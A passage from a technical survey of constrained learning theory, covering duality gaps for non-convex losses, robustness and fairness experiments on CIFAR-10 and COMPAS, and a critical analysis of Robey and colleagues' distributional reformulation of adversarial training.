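The 2020 theorem for convex losses does not cover many of the losses used in requirements. A classifier's error on one input jumps from 0 to 1 when its output crosses a threshold, so the error rate is not a convex function of the output. Neither is the share of people it labels high-risk. In early 2021, Chamon, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and Ribeiro, who had also written the paper on the empirical duality gap, extended the theory to such losses in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*.

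### The theorem

The problem has average constraints only:

$$P^\star=\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak D_0}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak D_i}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

Here $P^\star$ is the best value that a network can reach on the true distributions. The learner solves the dual of the sampled problem instead, and $\hat D^\star$ is the optimal value of that dual. The theorem bounds the distance between the two values. It refers to the closed convex hull of the networks, which contains every weighted average of networks and every limit of such averages. It holds if either of these conditions does:

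- All the losses are convex in the network's output.
- There are finitely many labels, the distribution of inputs for each label is non-atomic (no single input has positive probability), and the closed convex hull is decomposable. This means that if the hull contains two functions, it also contains every function that equals one of them on some measurable set of inputs and the other everywhere else.

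Both cases also share these assumptions. The losses lie between 0 and *B* and are *M*-Lipschitz. With probability 1 − δ, the sample average of a loss is within ζ of its true average for every network at once. For every function in the hull, some network is within α of it on average over the data. Some network meets the true limits with a margin of at least *M*α + *g*, and some network meets the sampled limits with a margin of at least *g*, where *g* > 0.

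Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − (3*m* + 2)δ,

$$\big|P^\star-\hat D^\star\big|\le(1+\bar\nu)(M\alpha+\zeta)$$

and some network that minimises the sampled Lagrangian at the optimal dual variables exceeds each limit by at most ζ on the true distribution. The number $\bar\nu$ is the largest sum of optimal dual variables among the dual problems that occur in the proof, and it is at most *B*/*g*.

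### Zero gap over functions

The proof starts with an ideal problem in which the learner may use any function in the hull and knows the true distributions. If the losses are convex, the gap is zero by Slater's condition. The non-convex case needs a different argument, and two classifiers are enough to show how it works:

| Classifier | Objective loss | Constraint loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
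| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The limit on the constraint loss is 0.3, so only B is allowed and the primal value is 0.5. The dual function is the smaller of the two Lagrangians,

$$\min\big(0.1+0.2\nu,\ 0.5-0.2\nu\big)$$

which is largest at ν = 1, where both equal 0.3. The duality gap is 0.2.

Now suppose the learner may build a new classifier that uses A on half of the inputs and B on the other half. If the split is chosen so that A and B each contribute half of their original losses, the new classifier's objective loss is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 and its constraint loss is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. It meets the limit and its objective equals the dual value, so the gap is zero.

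The half has to split the objective and constraint losses of both A and B evenly, all four at the same time. If, for example, A's constraint loss comes entirely from the inputs on which the new classifier uses A, the new classifier's constraint loss is already 0.5 before B adds anything.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and their distribution has no atoms. As a cut moves from 0 to 1, the amount of a loss to its left grows continuously from zero to the total, so at some point it is exactly half. To split two losses at once, we can slide a window from the left end to the right end, adjusting its width so that it always contains half of the first loss. The window starts to the left of the point that halves the first loss and ends to the right of it, covering everything on that side each time. The amounts of the second loss in these two positions add up to the total. If one is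 below half, the other is above half, so at some position in between the window contains exactly half of both losses.

Halving more quantities at once generally takes more cuts. Alexey Lyapunov's convexity theorem of 1940 covers any finite number of quantities. Let $q(Z)$ be the list of losses that each classifier incurs on a set *Z* of inputs. In the example, *q* of all inputs is (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), and *q* of the empty set is (0, 0, 0, 0). Lyapunov's theorem states that if none of these quantities has an atom, the lists $q(Z)$ for all sets *Z* form a convex set. Some set therefore has the list halfway between these two, and that set is the half we need. The same argument works for any other share *t* between 0 and 1. Decomposability then guarantees that the hull contains the classifier that uses A on this set and B elsewhere.

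So the attainable pairs of objective and constraint loss, together with all worse pairs, form a convex set. With the constraint loss on the horizontal axis and the objective loss on the vertical axis, each ν corresponds to a line of slope −ν that touches the set from below. The dual function at ν is the line's height where the constraint loss equals its limit. Because the set is convex, some line touches it at the best attainable point for that limit, so the highest line has the same height as the primal optimum and the duality gap is zero. A strictly feasible classifier ensures that this line is not vertical, which would correspond to no finite ν, because it gives the set a point to the left of the limit.

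The published proof keeps a separate entry in *q* for each label, so ten classes and one constraint give 40 entries instead of four. The theorem therefore requires finitely many labels, because Lyapunov's theorem can fail for infinitely many quantities. For regression, where labels are continuous, the four researchers divided the range of labels into ever finer intervals and assumed that the losses change smoothly from one interval to the next. Averaging over the labels before applying Lyapunov's theorem is simpler and leaves only 2(*m* + 1) entries whatever the labels are. Rahimi and colleagues accordingly require non-atomic inputs but place no restriction on the labels.

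The technique predates 2021. *Cross-Layer Designs in Coded Wireless Fading Networks with Multicast* (2010) used Lyapunov's theorem to prove a zero duality gap for allocating resources in wireless networks, where randomly varying channels supply the non-atomic distribution. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) describes how a non-atomic distribution "patches the holes" in the set of attainable values. Researchers have since extended the argument to constraints on measures of risk other than the average, in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023), and to equality constraints, in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025).

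### The cost of using networks

The learner has to use networks, and the average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. The proof bounds the resulting gap with the tightening argument of 2020, lowering every limit by *M*α. Let $P_\alpha$ be the optimal value over functions with these stricter limits, and $\tilde\nu$ the optimal dual variables. This problem has zero gap too, and its Lagrangian exceeds the original one by $M\alpha\sum_i\tilde\nu_i$. Since the hull contains all the networks, the dual value $D^\star$ over networks satisfies

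$$D^\star\ \ge\ P_\alpha-M\alpha\sum_i\tilde\nu_i$$

Some network lies within α of the function that attains $P_\alpha$. Its losses differ from that function's by at most *M*α, so it meets the original limits and its objective is at most $P_\alpha+M\alpha$. Hence $P^\star\le P_\alpha+M\alpha$. Combining this with weak duality gives

$$P^\star-\Big(1+\sum_i\tilde\nu_i\Big)M\alpha\ \le\ D^\star\ \le\ P^\star$$

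The 2020 bound compared the dual over networks with the best value over functions. This bound compares it with the best value over networks, so it limits the duality gap of the network problem, even though that problem is not convex.

### The cost of a finite sample

Replacing true averages with sample averages changes the Lagrangian by at most $(1+\sum_i\nu_i)\zeta$ for every network at once, so the dual value changes by at most the same amount. Adding this error to the previous one gives the theorem.

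The order of the steps matters. If the learner replaced the distributions by samples while it could still choose any function in the hull, it could memorise the sample, and a low loss there would be no evidence of a low loss on new data. If it moved to networks without first using the zero gap over functions, it would have no reason to expect a small gap.

As the classifier with a 30% error limit showed, solving the sampled constrained problem directly can rule out the true optimum. The four researchers gave an example where this happens on almost every sample, because two sampled constraints together exclude the better of two models unless a certain sample average is exactly zero. The dual learner also fails on this example. Neither model satisfies the constraints strictly, and the optimal dual variable grows without limit as the sample average approaches zero. The theorem doesn't cover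 this example because it assumes a strictly feasible network.

The feasibility guarantee holds for one constraint but can fail for two. Suppose both limits are 0.3 and two classifiers have zero objective loss, one with constraint losses of 0.4 and 0.1 and the other with 0.1 and 0.4. A third classifier meets both limits easily but has an objective loss of 0.1. For any weights ν₁ and ν₂, the average of the first two Lagrangians is −0.05(ν₁ + ν₂), which is never positive, so the optimal weights are both zero. At these weights, only the first two classifiers minimise the Lagrangian, and each breaks a limit. The published proof counts a satisfied constraint as having zero slack instead of negative slack, which hides the fact that the violations cancel on average.

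Averaging avoids this problem. The researchers showed that if the learner runs the primal-dual algorithm for *T* rounds and then draws one of the *T* networks at random, the expected loss exceeds each limit by at most ζ plus a term that shrinks as 1/*T*. This holds because each weight starts at zero and rises each round by at least the step size times the violation, so a bounded weight implies a bounded total violation. With classifiers A and B and a step size of 0.1, the algorithm picks A for about 50 rounds, until ν reaches 1, and then switches between the two. After 1,000 rounds the average constraint loss is about 0.31. Earlier work on fairness had used such random mixtures to get a zero duality gap. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, call these mixtures impractical in virtually all modern applications.

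### Sample size, richness and difficulty

In unconstrained learning, a richer class of models fits better but needs more data. The bound $(1+\bar\nu)(M\alpha+\zeta)$ adds the difficulty of the requirements, measured by the dual variables, to this trade-off. In the example with A and B, ν = 1, so raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the best objective loss by 0.01. With a larger ν, the same relaxation would lower the loss more.

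If *M* = 1, α = 0.01, ζ = 0.02 and the dual variables sum to 1, the bound is 0.06. If the requirement is so strict that they sum to 20, the bound is 0.63, which is too large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1. With the sum back at 1, a richer network with α = 0.005 and ζ = 0.04 has a bound of 0.09. With 16 times as much data, ζ falls to a quarter of its value for both networks, and both bounds are 0.03. With still more data, the richer network has the lower bound. The researchers therefore recommend relaxing the constraints as well as using a simpler model when data are scarce.

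The difficulty affects only the objective. Each constraint can be violated by at most the ζ for its own distribution, whatever the dual variables are. But ζ depends on the number of samples from that distribution, so for a constraint on a group that makes up 2% of the data, it is about seven times as large as for the whole dataset.

### Discrete inputs

If there is only one possible input, we cannot use A on half of the inputs, and the gap stays at 0.2. Now suppose there are *n* equally likely inputs, with *n* odd, and that A's losses are the same on every input, as are B's. The constraint allows A on at most (*n* − 1)/2 inputs, so the best objective loss is 0.3 + 0.2/*n*. The dual value is still 0.3, so the gap is 0.2/*n*, which is 0.067 for three inputs and 0.0002 for 1,001.

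In practice, then, the important quantity is the probability of the most likely input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives a general bound for classification error. If no input has probability above $p_{\max}$, an algorithm can turn a randomized classifier into a deterministic one and, with probability 1 − δ, increase the error by at most a constant times $\sqrt{p_{\max}\ln(1/\delta)}$. For 10,000 equally likely inputs and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.017.

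Digital images violate the assumption that the data distribution has no atoms, because each pixel takes one of 256 values. This matters little, since no single photograph has a noticeable probability. The assumption is more restrictive for tables with a few categorical columns, where many people share the same record. A single continuous column is enough to remove the atoms.

### How far a network is from decomposable

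Networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, but a classifier that switches from A to B at a boundary generally jumps there. So, as *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* notes, decomposability is incompatible with continuous or smooth classes. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that fixed-size networks form a highly non-convex set, except possibly for a few exotic activation functions.

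The theorem requires only that the closed convex hull be decomposable. This hull can include functions with jumps, because it contains limits of continuous functions. For example, two ReLU units can make a ramp from 0 to 1 of width 0.01, and on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 its average distance from a jump is 0.0025. Narrower ramps come closer but need larger weights. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) shows more generally that, for a fixed architecture, approaching a function the architecture cannot represent requires parameters that grow without bound.

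The main difficulty is keeping α small, because a decomposable hull contains far more than classifiers with one jump. For example, it contains a classifier whose output alternates between 0 and 1 on 1,000 equal stripes. A network with one input and ten hidden ReLU units has at most 11 linear pieces, so its average distance from this classifier is at least 0.489, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0.5. A larger network can fit these stripes but not arbitrarily fine ones. Any class simple enough to learn from samples has the same limitation, so a decomposable hull and a small α can't occur together unless the class is trivial. Rahimi and colleagues describe this as a conflict between duality, which needs a very large class, and generalisation, which needs a small one. They resolve it with kernel classes that grow with the sample.

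As stated, the non-convex half of the theorem gives no useful bound for a fixed network. But its proof uses α for only one function, the optimal one under the slightly stricter limits. If that function is simple, a network may come close to it, and the bound is then informative. Nobody can check this condition in advance, and it gives weaker support for dual training than the theorem appears to offer.

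### Does the argument survive a robust loss?

The theorem covers losses that depend only on the classifier's output at *x*, but the robust loss depends on its outputs at every *x* + δ with δ in Δ. Suppose a new classifier uses A on *Z* and B elsewhere. An attacker can move an input in *Z* near the boundary out of *Z*, where it is classified by B. The new classifier's robust loss on *Z* is therefore not equal to A's, and the proof fails at this step.

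How much the boundary effect raises the robust loss depends on the shape of *Z*. Let inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let an attacker move each by up to 0.03. Classifier A has a nominal loss of 0.1 and a robust loss of 0.9 on every input, while both of B's losses are 0.5. The nominal loss must be at most 0.3. If A classifies the left half and B the right, the robust loss would be 0.7 without the boundary effect. The effect can raise the loss from 0.5 to 0.9 on a strip of width 0.03 on B's side, which brings the robust loss to as much as 0.712. If *Z* instead consists of 500 thin stripes, every input is within reach of both classifiers, and the robust loss can reach 0.9, which is no better than using A alone. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that a suitable *Z* exists but does not specify its shape.

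*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) shows that, for two classes, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk plus a weighted perimeter of the region that the classifier assigns to one class. Switching between two classifiers can add to this perimeter wherever they disagree.

Convex losses don't need the switching argument, because averaging the outputs of two classifiers gives a robust loss no higher than the average of their robust losses. For cross-entropy, the ideal problem over functions still has zero duality gap under Slater's condition. But going from functions to networks needs a stronger assumption, that the network is close to the ideal function at every input and not just on average. A network could differ from the ideal function only on bands of width 0.001 spaced 0.05 apart. These bands hold 2% of the inputs, but an attacker with a reach of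 0.03 can move every input into one.

The theorem in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, like those of 2020, requires distributions that are fixed before training. The worst-case distribution depends on the model, and the researchers call it beyond the scope of their work and refer readers to Robey and colleagues.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and COMPAS

The robustness experiment on CIFAR-10 followed the 2020 design, with a limit on the loss on images perturbed by PGD. The experiment doesn't test the non-convex part of the theorem, because cross-entropy is convex in the output. The training attack used ε = 0.01 or 0.02, at most about two thirds of the usual 8/255, and the limit on the attacked loss was 0.1 or 0.4.

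Constrained training produced classifiers that were considerably more robust than an ordinarily trained one and had better nominal accuracy than adversarially trained ones. It needed two to five times as many epochs as adversarial training. The researchers chose the limits on the loss by trial and error to reach particular levels of adversarial accuracy, so constraining the loss still requires tuning when the target is an accuracy.

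Unlike a fixed penalty, the dual variable changed greatly during training. With ε = 0.01 and a limit of 0.1, it rose above 200 early on, then fell and ended between 0 and 0.5, when the attacked images had almost no influence on the objective. To see whether the early phase had a lasting effect, the researchers continued training the constrained network on the nominal loss alone. The resulting network was less robust than the constrained one but more robust than one trained on the nominal loss from a random start. They concluded that the constraint had led the network to a region that ordinary training doesn't easily find, where good nominal solutions are also more robust.

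The fairness experiment did use a non-convex constraint. In the COMPAS data, 45.5% of people reoffended, as did 52.3% of African-Americans, who make up more than half the sample. A logistic classifier without constraints was 68.5% accurate. It predicted that 38.4% of people in the test set would reoffend, with rates of 52.2% for African-Americans and 24.1% for Caucasians. The researchers then required that the predicted rate in each of four racial groups be at most one percentage point above the overall predicted rate.

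A predicted rate counts how many outputs exceed 0.5, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. For the network updates, they replaced the count with a steep sigmoid, and they trained for 1,000 epochs with a dual update after each. The overall predicted rate barely changed, ending at 38.9%, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. The rate for Caucasians rose to 39.8%, close to their actual rate of 39.1%. The rate for African-Americans ended 1.5 points above the average across races, so the one-point limit did not quite hold on the test data. The unconstrained model had more false negatives among Caucasians, while the constrained one had more among African-Americans. The constrained model brought the predicted rates closer together partly by reversing the effect of race. Being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending by almost 30% in the unconstrained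 model and lowered them by 40% in the constrained one.

These results show that the algorithm can handle a rate constraint, but the theorem doesn't explain them. The rate is not Lipschitz. The researchers' bound for the sigmoid assumes that every output stays some distance from the threshold. Its error per unit of dual variable is 0.62 if that distance is 0.1, and falls to 0.04 only at 0.5, the largest possible distance. The inputs probably have atoms, because race and the number of past offences are discrete. The convex hull of logistic classifiers is also not decomposable. With a single input variable, each logistic classifier only rises or only falls, so an average of them can't go from 0 to 1 and back to 0, but a function that uses one classifier on some inputs and another on the rest can.

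## October 2021: the worst case rewritten as a distribution over perturbations

The theorems of 2020 and early 2021 don't cover attacked images, whose distribution changes with the network. Robey and colleagues avoided this limitation by making the choice of perturbation part of the dual problem. They started from the semi-infinite program for the robust loss, gave every perturbation of every data point its own dual variable, and found that these variables form a probability distribution over Δ. Proposition 3.1 equates the robust loss with the largest expected loss under any such distribution, and Proposition 3.2 gives a formula for the distribution that attains it.

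In a small example with a single data point, a perturbation δ is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss at δ equals δ. The worst perturbation is δ = 1, so the robust loss is 1.

### From infinitely many constraints to a density

For a fixed classifier, the robust loss is the optimal value of

$$\min_t\ \mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for almost every }(x,\delta,y)$$

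where $t(x,y)$ is a ceiling on the loss of one data point. "Almost every" means that the constraint may fail on a set of zero volume. Each constraint gets a non-negative weight $\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)$. Write $\mathfrak p(x,y)$ for the density of the data. Collecting the terms of the Lagrangian that contain *t* gives

$$L=\int t(x,y)\Big[\mathfrak p(x,y)-\int_\Delta\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,d\delta\Big]dx\,dy+\int\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\,dx\,d\delta\,dy$$

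To get the dual function, we minimise the Lagrangian over *t*, which can be any real number. The example has one data point, so the bracket is 1 minus the total weight. If the weights add up to 0.8, the first term is 0.2*t*, and the Lagrangian goes to −∞ as *t* goes to −∞. If they add up to 1.2, the first term is −0.2*t*, and the Lagrangian goes to −∞ as *t* grows. The minimum is finite only if the weights add up to exactly 1, in which case *t* drops out.

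For a whole data distribution, the same argument forces the weights over Δ to integrate to $\mathfrak p(x,y)$ at almost every data point. Dividing them by $\mathfrak p(x,y)$ gives a function $\lambda(\delta\mid x,y)$ that is non-negative and integrates to 1. This is the perturbation distribution, and the dual problem is to choose it:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\big]\Big]$$

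Proposition 3.1 states that minimising this maximum over θ gives the same optimal value as adversarial training. It requires the *p*-th power of the loss to have a finite integral for some *p* strictly between 1 and ∞, and λ ranges over densities whose *q*-th power has a finite integral, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. The losses in the paper are bounded, so they meet the requirement. The restriction on λ matters more, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one perturbation has no density and is therefore excluded.

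Robey and colleagues justify the zero gap by noting that the problem is linear in *t* once θ is fixed. Linear programs with infinitely many variables can have a duality gap, so this step needs a separate check. No average can exceed the maximum, so the dual value is at most the robust loss. To show that it is also at least the robust loss, let λ be uniform on the perturbations whose loss is within 0.01 of the largest. If these perturbations fill a positive volume, λ is a valid density and its expected loss is within 0.01 of the worst case. In the example, λ is uniform between 0.99 and 1, and its expected loss is 0.995. The same construction works for any number smaller than 0.01, so the two values are equal.

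The check also shows that the proposition can fail for some perturbation sets, although Robey and colleagues say that their results apply to arbitrary ones. If Δ consists of the interval from 0 to 1 and the isolated point 2, with the loss still equal to δ, the robust loss is 2. No density can put any probability on a single point, so the dual value is 1. If Δ is a finite list, such as "leave the image alone or flip it", it has zero volume and therefore no densities. The result requires a loss that is continuous in δ and a Δ in which every perturbation has a positive volume of others close to it. The usual pixel-wise limit satisfies the condition on Δ.

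### A formula for the best distribution

Proposition 3.2 takes *p* = *q* = 2 and looks at one data point at a time. Its proof adds a condition to the problem, a bound *c* on the integral of the squared density:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \int_\Delta \ell(\delta)\,\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta=1,\qquad\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)^2\,d\delta\le c$$

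where $\ell(\delta)$ is short for the loss at the perturbed input. The squared integral measures how concentrated a density is. If Δ has volume 1, it equals 1 for the uniform density and grows without limit as the probability gathers around a point.

The problem is convex, and it has a zero duality gap by Slater's condition if *c* leaves any room at all beyond the uniform density. Give the normalisation a multiplier μ and the squared integral a multiplier γ/2. (Here γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning.) The Lagrangian is

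$$\int_\Delta\Big[\ell(\delta)\,\lambda(\delta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lambda(\delta)^2-\mu\,\lambda(\delta)\Big]d\delta+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}c+\mu$$

Since λ can take any non-negative value at each δ, whatever its values elsewhere, we can maximise the bracket separately at each δ. Robey and colleagues prove this exchange with a theorem about decomposable spaces, which was a demanding condition for networks and costs nothing here, because λ is an arbitrary function. Setting the derivative $\ell(\delta)-\gamma\lambda(\delta)-\mu$ to zero, and replacing negative solutions with zero, gives

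$$\lambda^\star(\delta\mid x,y)=\Big[\frac{\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-\mu}{\gamma}\Big]_+\qquad\text{with}\qquad\int_\Delta\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-\mu\big]_+\,d\delta=\gamma$$

The formula is like flooding the loss landscape over Δ up to the level μ. Perturbations whose loss is at or below μ get no probability, and the rest get probability density in proportion to how far their loss exceeds μ. The integral of this excess over Δ is γ. Both μ and γ depend on the data point and the classifier.

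In the example, raising the water level from 0 towards 1 leaves a shrinking triangle next to δ = 1:

| Choice of λ | γ | Density | Expected loss | Squared integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (μ → −∞) | → ∞ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| μ = 0 | 0.5 | 2δ | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| μ = 0.9 | 0.005 | 200(δ − 0.9) above 0.9 | 0.967 | 13.3 |
| μ = 0.99 | 0.00005 | 20,000(δ − 0.99) above 0.99 | 0.997 | 133 |
| All probability at δ = 1 | – | none | 1 | – |

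Robey and colleagues call the case μ = 0 over-smoothed. In this case the density λ is proportional to the loss, and they use it to derive their training algorithm. They call the case where γ goes to zero under-smoothed, and in that limit λ concentrates on the worst perturbation.

### Is the equivalence exact?

For μ between 0 and 1, the expected loss in the example is 1 − (1 − μ)/3. In terms of the bound on the squared integral it is

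$$1-\frac{4}{9c}\qquad\text{for }c\ge\tfrac43$$

This is below 1 for every finite *c*. The average under any other density is also below 1, because a density puts all of its probability on values of δ below 1. The maximum in Proposition 3.1 is therefore a supremum, since densities can come as close to the robust loss as we like but never reach it. The two optimal values are still equal after this correction.

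The problem is more serious for Proposition 3.2, which claims to give a solution of that maximisation. The proof takes an optimal density λ*, observes that its squared integral must be finite, and chooses *c* at least that large, so that the added bound does not exclude λ*. This assumes that an optimal density exists. In the example there is none, the bound is active for every *c*, and the formula solves a different problem for each *c*. The original problem does not determine *c*, or equivalently γ, so someone has to choose it.

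An optimal density does exist when the loss has a flat top. If the loss is δ up to 0.7 and stays at 0.7 up to δ = 1, every density supported on [0.7, 1] attains the robust loss of 0.7. The formula still doesn't give an optimal density. With μ = 0.6, it puts some probability on δ between 0.6 and 0.7, and the expected loss is 0.695. The same happens for any loss that varies continuously over a connected Δ, because the loss takes every value between μ and its maximum, and the formula gives positive density to every perturbation with loss above μ. With γ > 0, the formula is exact for a continuous loss on a connected Δ only if the loss is the same for every perturbation.

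Because the set of candidates contains no point masses, Robey and colleagues infer that the optimal λ is non-atomic. That inference also requires an optimum to exist. For bounded losses, we can enlarge the set of multipliers until one attains 1 in the example, but that multiplier assigns probability 1 to every interval from 1 − *s* to 1 and probability 0 to the point 1. It isn't a probability distribution in the usual sense, and nobody can sample from it.

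The simple fix is to let λ be any probability distribution, with or without a density. If the loss is continuous and Δ is closed and bounded, the maximum then exists, and a distribution that puts all its probability on a worst perturbation attains it. Robey and colleagues mention this reading when they describe their result as a linear lifting of the original maximisation. Proposition 3.1 is then almost obvious, because the largest possible weighted average of a set of numbers is the largest number in the set.

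### Are worst-case perturbations essential?

From the two propositions, Robey and colleagues conclude that "finding worst-case perturbation is not essential" to solving the robust problem. Suppose classifier A has the loss δ from the example, and classifier B has a loss of 0.8 whatever the perturbation. Robust training selects B, because its worst-case loss is 0.8 and A's is 1. Sampling from the over-smoothed distribution selects A, because A's expected loss is then 0.667. Sampling selects B again once μ exceeds 0.4 for A, or equivalently once *c* exceeds 2.22. A distribution that is too smooth can therefore change which classifier is selected as well as the estimated loss.

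The part of the claim that remains is that coming close to the worst case is enough. Suppose that for every classifier the expected loss under its λ is within *s* of its robust loss. Then the classifier that minimises the expected loss has a robust loss within *s* of the best possible. Its robust loss is at most its expected loss plus *s*, which is at most the most robust classifier's expected loss plus *s*, which is at most the best robust loss plus *s*. Adversarial training would have the same guarantee if PGD's perturbations always came within *s* of the worst case.

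The reformulation also doesn't make near-worst perturbations easier to find. As Robey and colleagues emphasise, it turns a non-concave search over δ into a linear problem over λ, whatever the network. But the linear problem has infinitely many variables, and solving it with a small γ requires knowing which perturbations have a loss above μ. Anybody who could sample from that set could also attack the network successfully, so the hardness results for checking networks still apply.

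How smooth λ is matters much more for images than it does on a line. For any non-negative loss, sampling in proportion to the loss gives an expected loss of

$$m+\frac{v}{m}$$

where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the loss under uniform random perturbations. In the example *m* = 1/2 and *v* = 1/12, which gives 2/3. Now let the perturbation have *d* coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and let the loss be their average. The worst case is still 1 and *m* is still 0.5, but the random coordinates largely cancel, so *v* is only 1/(12*d*). The expected loss is 0.5 + 1/(6*d*). For the 3,072 values of a small colour image, this is 0.50005. Sampling exactly from the over-smoothed distribution would be practically the same as adding uniform noise, whose effect on a classifier is known to be weak.

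To do better, λ must be extremely concentrated. For the same loss and *d* = 3,072, a density with an expected loss of 0.9 must put at least half of its probability on perturbations with a loss of 0.8 or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, these perturbations fill less than $10^{-240}$ of the volume of Δ, so the squared integral exceeds $10^{239}$. Such a λ is non-atomic only in a technical sense. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the right γ is unknown in advance and may be arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, their sampler takes noisy gradient steps on the loss, which lead it to perturbations that exact sampling from the over-smoothed density would almost never produce.

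A distribution may still help during training. If the loss has two peaks of about the same height, training on one worst perturbation leaves out the other peak, and the classifier may lower one by raising the other. Samples from a concentrated λ fall on both peaks. Neither proposition addresses this argument about training.

Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reprints the paper as its opening chapter with some changes. The chapter omits the sentence about worst-case perturbations not being essential. Both propositions are otherwise unchanged, with a maximum and a positive γ, and a figure caption still states that a non-atomic distribution can recover the robust loss. The chapter writes out the limiting case, in which all probability is on a worst perturbation, and lists better approximations of γ and μ as future work. It also requires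 the constraints to hold for all perturbations, where the 2021 paper required almost all. With a continuous loss, that change naturally leads to multipliers that can have atoms, but the chapter still restricts them to densities.

### Data augmentation as a fixed distribution

Data augmentation means training on randomly changed copies of the data. In the terms of Proposition 3.1 it is what remains if somebody fixes λ in advance and skips the maximisation. Robey and colleagues use this to place several older methods in one family:

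- Adding Gaussian noise to the images corresponds to a normal distribution for λ, the same for every data point.
- Cutout removes a random patch of the image. The perturbation is whatever change blanks the patch, so it depends on the image.
- CutMix replaces a random patch with a patch from another image.
- A generative model *G* turns a short vector of random numbers into a perturbation. If the vector is much shorter than the image, the perturbations lie on a thin surface inside the space of all possible changes.

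This is a useful account of what these methods have in common. In each case, the expected loss is a lower bound on the robust loss for any Δ that contains all the perturbations. In the example, uniform noise gives an expected loss of 0.5, while the worst case is 1. A better choice of λ can narrow or close that gap.

Strictly, however, few of these methods use a distribution from the set of densities in Proposition 3.1. Gaussian noise has a density but must be truncated to fit within a bounded Δ. Cutout chooses from a finite number of patches per image, so its λ is a sum of point masses. The generative surface has zero volume, so a distribution on it has no density either. CutMix also mixes the two labels in proportion to the area of the patch, whereas the formula leaves *y* unchanged. Robey and colleagues offer a way to avoid most of these problems by replacing *x* + δ with a general transformation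 *G*(*x*, δ). The distribution is then over the transformation's parameters, such as the position of the patch, and a density is easy to define if they are continuous.

They also cite earlier work in which Gaussian noise beat almost all previous defences against common image corruptions. It doesn't work as well against attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick perturbations at random.

The over-smoothed λ sits between augmentation and attack, and the algebra shows how close it is to the former. Suppose a training step draws perturbations in proportion to the loss and then treats them as fixed. For one data point, the average gradient is

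$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\ell^2\big]}{2\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\ell\big]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over uniform perturbations. The step has the same direction as a step of noise augmentation with the loss squared. Squaring gives more influence to the perturbations that hurt most, but in high dimensions uniform noise rarely produces any.

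### Adversarial distributional training

Dong, Deng and colleagues had already proposed maximising over distributions of perturbations in February 2020, in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. They argued that existing methods each generate training examples with a particular attack, so the resulting robustness may not hold against unseen attacks. They replaced the attack with a distribution, learned for each input, and trained the classifier on the expected loss under the worst such distribution. They gave three ways of representing the distribution, from Gaussians to implicit distributions, which are easy to sample from but have no explicit formula for the density.

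The objective also contains an entropic regulariser, which rewards λ for being spread out. To see its effect, let λ be any density and let the attacker maximise

$$\int_\Delta\ell(\delta)\,\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta-w\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\log\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta$$

with a weight *w* > 0. Maximising separately at each δ, as before, gives a density proportional to $e^{\ell(\delta)/w}$. In the one-dimensional example with *w* = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.900, and it tends to 1 as *w* goes to zero. The squared integral in Proposition 3.2 has much the same role. The difference is that its density is exactly zero below the water level, while the entropic one gives every perturbation some probability.

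In both cases, the regulariser keeps λ from collapsing onto the worst perturbation. Dong and colleagues put it in the objective, so a reader can see that the problem has been modified, whereas in Proposition 3.2 it enters through the proof. Neither regularised problem equals the robust loss except in the limit or for a constant loss. Both need a much weaker regulariser in high dimensions. With the averaged loss over 3,072 coordinates, *w* = 0.1 gives an expected loss of 0.5003, and reaching 0.9 requires *w* to be about 0.00003. Restricting λ to a family such as Gaussians can further lower the value the attacker reaches, since the family may not contain the best density.

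Robey and colleagues added a derivation from semi-infinite duality, which explains why a distribution appears, and a formula for its shape that doesn't require choosing a family of distributions.

### Moving the data, and playing a game

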